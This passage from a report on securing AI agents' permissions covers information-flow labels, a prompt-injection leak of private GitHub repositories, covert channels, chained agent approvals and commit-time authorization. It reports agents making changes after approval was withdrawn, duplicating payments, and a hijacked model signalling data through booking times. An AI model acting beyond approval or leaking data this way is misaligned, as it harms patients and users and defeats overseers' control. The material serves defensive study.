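- The agent may write if *S*ᵣ ⊇ *S*ₐ and *I*ᵣ ⊆ *I*ₐ.

In the GitHub demonstration, the agent would have needed the private repository's secrecy label to read it. The public repository doesn't have that label, so the program that enforces the rules would have blocked the agent from writing there.

The same rule would protect the calendar invitation, but it would also stop the assistant from booking the follow-up. The assistant needs the label `p-17` to read p-17. The calendar doesn't have that label, because the billing clerk can read the calendar. The clinic therefore needs an exception, such as a trusted booking tool that accepts only a patient number and a time. A hijacked model could still send a little information through its choice of time. With 32 free times, it could send at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits per booking, far less than a written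 diagnosis.

GitHub uses part of this scheme in Agentic Workflows, a feature in which agents maintain repositories. It enforces the integrity labels, so a maintainer can limit an agent to text from trusted contributors. According to GitHub Next, the system tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet enforce them, so this filter can't prevent leaks between repositories. GitHub (2025) added a similar "lockdown mode" to its MCP server, which hides from the agent any text in public repositories written by people who can't change the code there. Such filtering suits an agent that reviews code, but the clinic can't hide every outsider's text, because Rao needs the referral letter in the summary.

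In July 2026, the same kind of leak occurred in Agentic Workflows. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security extracted private data by posting a single issue in a public repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, so the case doesn't show that a careful setup would fail. But such mistakes are easy to make. According to GitHub, if a developer sets an integrity level without naming any repositories, the agent's access defaults to all of them, although its token may limit it further.

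Other safeguards restrict what the agent can send out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes running the agent in an isolated container behind a firewall, but warns that an agent can hide secrets in public comments. The firewall can't block those comments if commenting is part of the agent's job. GitHub also scans calls from its MCP server to public repositories and by default blocks any that contain a recognisable secret (GitHub, 2025). The scan would catch a password, but probably not other private information such as a salary or a diagnosis.

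A safeguard can have its own access control bugs. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* records one in the GitHub MCP server's lockdown mode. When several users shared a server, it ran everyone's lockdown queries with the first user's credentials.

### Harmless permissions that combine

When several agents work together, they can leak a record even if no single agent has all the permissions needed to do so. Suppose the clinic has an intake agent that reads referral letters and writes notes. It can open a restricted record only if an approval agent agrees, and the approval agent bases its decision on those notes. A letter could lead the intake agent to write a note that makes the request look urgent, and the approval agent might then release p-19. Someone who reviews each agent's permissions separately could miss this.

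Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before anyone runs the agents. The security team draws a network with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if they can exchange messages. It keeps only the arrows that connect distant parts of the organisation. To measure distance, it arranges all resources in a tree and calculates

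*d* = *F* · 2^−(2*D*+1),

where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1. For sensitive resources *F* is 1.75, so the distance between one in Finance and one in Engineering is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. For two in the same finance team, at depth 3, it is 1.75/128, or about 0.014. When agents interact through a shared resource, the strength of the arrow is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read.

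The team then searches the network for these patterns:

- An agent that can approve access influences the agent that will use it.
- An agent that wants access influences the agent that approves it, as at the clinic.
- Influence connects areas that the organisation wants to keep apart, such as patient records and marketing.

In Parisel's example, one agent puts evidence in a review queue, and another reads that evidence and decides whether to release something the first agent wants. Both agents stay within the limit for a single agent, but the analysis flags the pair. The clinic could give the decision to a person or have the approval agent work from verified facts instead of the notes.

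Parisel's method could miss the clinic's intake and approval agents. The example drops every arrow below about 0.22, and the distance between these two agents could be much smaller because both work with patient records. A lower threshold would catch the pair but leave more arrows to review. The method also ignores the order of events and counts reading and deleting the same record as zero distance apart. Parisel demonstrates it only on an invented company, so nobody knows how many of its warnings would be useful.

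Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved problems in agent authorization, along with enforcement while the agent is running. Simple caps exist, such as the limit of five runs an hour on a workflow in GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows*. This kind of cap restricts how often an agent can repeat a harmful combination of actions, but the agent may be able to do the harm in a single run.

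### Approvals that end before the action takes effect

Suppose Rao approves a new dose for p-17 at 10:00, the assistant prepares the change, and Rao withdraws the approval at 10:02. At 10:03 the assistant sends the change to the records service. Rao still has permission to write to p-17, the token is valid and the record hasn't changed, so the service accepts the change. A short credential lifetime doesn't solve this, because Rao withdrew the approval before the credential expired. Checking the access control list doesn't either, because the approval for this change is in another system.

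Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks the authority for an action in the same indivisible step that makes the action permanent. For Rao's change, it would need five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Grant | Rao's approval is still in force and names this exact change |
| Premises | The record is still the version Rao approved the change for |
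| Dependencies | Any required earlier step, such as a pharmacist's check, is complete |
| Binding | The request matches the approved record, operation and text |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this run of the task |

The check works like this:

1. The assistant proposes the change. It can say which approvals might apply but can't supply the evidence for them.
2. A trusted program gets signed evidence from the systems responsible for each fact.
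3. A monitor called CommitGate looks for one approval that meets all the conditions.
4. If the records service also stores the approvals, it locks the record, repeats the check and writes the change before releasing the lock.
5. If a separate service stores them, that service issues a reservation for this exact change, which works once and soon expires. The records service uses up the reservation as it writes.
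6. If any condition fails, the record stays as it was.

All the evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose Rao approves the change for version 7 of the record, and a laboratory result then turns it into version 8. Rao approves the change again for version 8 but withdraws that approval an hour later, forgetting the earlier one. A careless check would find an approval still in force (for version 7) and an approval for the current version (withdrawn), and would let the change through. If *J* stands for an approval and *s* for a condition, the careless check tests

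∀*s* ∃*J*: *J* meets *s*,

whereas commit-time authorization requires

∃*J* ∀*s*: *J* meets *s*.

A reservation remains usable for a short time after Rao withdraws the approval behind it. If it lasts 10 seconds and each service's clock is within one second of the true time, the change could go through up to 12 seconds after the approval service issues the reservation.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about problems, since fixed, in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the agent's action went beyond what the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

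He then tested whether models notice on their own that an approval has ended. The prompt told them to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, and one of these then changed partway through the task. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
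| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The figures for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs in which Anthropic's API returned a refusal. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for itself. Notices can't replace the final check, because an approval can end after the model reads its last text.

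With commit-time authorization, no unauthorized changes went through. This was guaranteed because the service and the scoring used the same rule. The service also didn't refuse any change in the runs where approval stayed in force, which is a more informative result.

In another test, agents repaired software and published it with OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models made 12 attempts after someone had silently withdrawn permission to publish to the live system. All 12 went through without a permission check, and none did with one. In 11 of the blocked cases, the agent instead published to a test system, which it had separate permission to do.

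CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Refusals are a bigger drawback. When an approval depended on the version of a whole record, a change to a field the agent hadn't read blocked its write. When sixteen programs tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other fifteen approvals out of date. The clinic could reduce such refusals by linking an approval for a dose to the medication list alone. Santos-Grueiro also notes that the method can't take back information an agent has already disclosed.

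### One approval, two payments

A retry can repeat an action that the user approved only once. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe a user who approves a transfer of $500. The agent gets a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation is lost. The agent then gets a new token and sends another $500, which the single-use limit doesn't prevent because each token is used only once.

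Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 trials, using three families of models, in which the agent couldn't be sure whether its action had succeeded. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of the trials, and in 58% of those where a confirmation had been lost. Repeating a request is often sensible, since the action may have failed.

Their system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of each approval, separate from any token. The record identifies the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may happen. A payment goes through these stages:

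1. **Issued.** The system creates the record. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record and no new permission.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the payment, the system marks the record as in use and gives the payment a fixed key. If two agents try this at the same moment, only one succeeds.
3. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and the system closes the record.

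If the confirmation gets lost after stage 2, the system repeats the request with the same key. The bank finds that it has already made this payment and returns the earlier receipt. If *b* is the number of times the user approved, then

payments made ≤ payments started ≤ permissions issued ≤ *b*.

The first inequality holds only if the bank ignores repeated keys. The clinic's harness already numbers each booking so that repeats can be ignored, but if the model writes a new call after a timeout, the harness may treat it as a new booking. A record of the approval lets the harness match the new call to the original booking.

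Progent and two other systems that check whether an action is permissible allowed every repeated action tested. CapLease produced no duplicate payments in the tests, including 12,000 in which the researchers crashed and restarted the program at various points, as long as the receiving service ignored repeated keys. An ordinary server with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored record, not from a new kind of token.

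The system also has to recognise the same action when it is written differently, such as transfers of "500" and "500.00". It missed 0.9% of such pairs, compared with 13.9% before the researchers added rules for each tool. It can't stop a repeated action if the harness asks Rao to approve again and Rao agrees, because that is a new approval. The second prompt should therefore warn Rao that the first attempt may have succeeded.

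### What human approval adds

Unlike these records, a person can judge what Rao wanted. But Anthropic's figures for Claude Code showed that people accept nearly every prompt and miss most dangerous commands. Claude Desktop also asks for confirmation of each call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs gives no figure for this and sells an alternative.

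Reading the approval prompt carefully isn't always enough either. In one of the advisories, the coding assistant Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments, so even a user who read every word on the screen would have approved a different command from the one shown. Ordinary code should write the approval prompt from the exact request, and the service should refuse any request that differs from the one approved.

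Approval is most useful for rare actions that nobody can undo. Rao can cancel a wrong appointment but can't take back an email that contains a diagnosis. The clinic could let the assistant book appointments freely and require approval for each email to an outsider, with the recipient and full text on the screen. Rao may also read approval prompts more carefully if they are rare.

Another option is to review the result instead of each step. InfoQ (2026) reports that agents in GitHub's workflows can only propose changes, which the system holds and analyses before committing. This works well for code, where a reviewer can compare the old and new versions. It doesn't prevent the agent from reading sensitive data, since the agent has already seen the data before it proposes a change. Surapani and colleagues add that people should be able to stop an agent while it works and challenge its actions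 afterwards, which requires a record that traces each action to a person.

### The objection that tight limits make agents less useful

Some people argue that narrow permissions defeat the purpose of an agent, and that staff who keep getting refusals will give the agent a broad key. There is some evidence that narrow permissions make agents less useful. Several of the controls tested on AgentDojo reduced the share of tasks completed, and CommitGate refused writes because of irrelevant changes. Invariant Labs argues that permissions attached to tokens are often too rigid for agents, though it was promoting its own product as the solution. It is much less clear that refusals lead staff to grant broad keys. Many broad permissions may come from default settings, such as GitHub's access to all repositories, rather than frustration.

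Limiting an agent to fewer tools can also make it cheaper and faster. GitHub found that loading only three to ten of the most used tools, instead of all the default groups, reduced the text in the model's context window by roughly 60% to 90%. With the default groups, a developer who needs only two common tools, one for reading files and one for reading proposed changes, would load 27.

Broad keys also create risks. Datadog's *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen tokens, among other means, to map companies' GitHub accounts. Most requests were for public data, but some attackers appear to have copied private repositories. A token limited to one repository would have exposed much less.

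What happens after a refusal partly determines how much usefulness an agent loses. When Xu and colleagues tested an agent on 100 tasks under attack, it safely completed 9 with a bare refusal, 37 when the refusal included a structured explanation, and 55 when the agent also used the reason to make a new plan. The agents in the OpenHands test recovered so often because their instructions named a permitted alternative. If the records service refuses to let Rao's assistant open p-19, it could likewise explain how to request access from that patient's doctor, so that Rao has less reason to look for a broader key.
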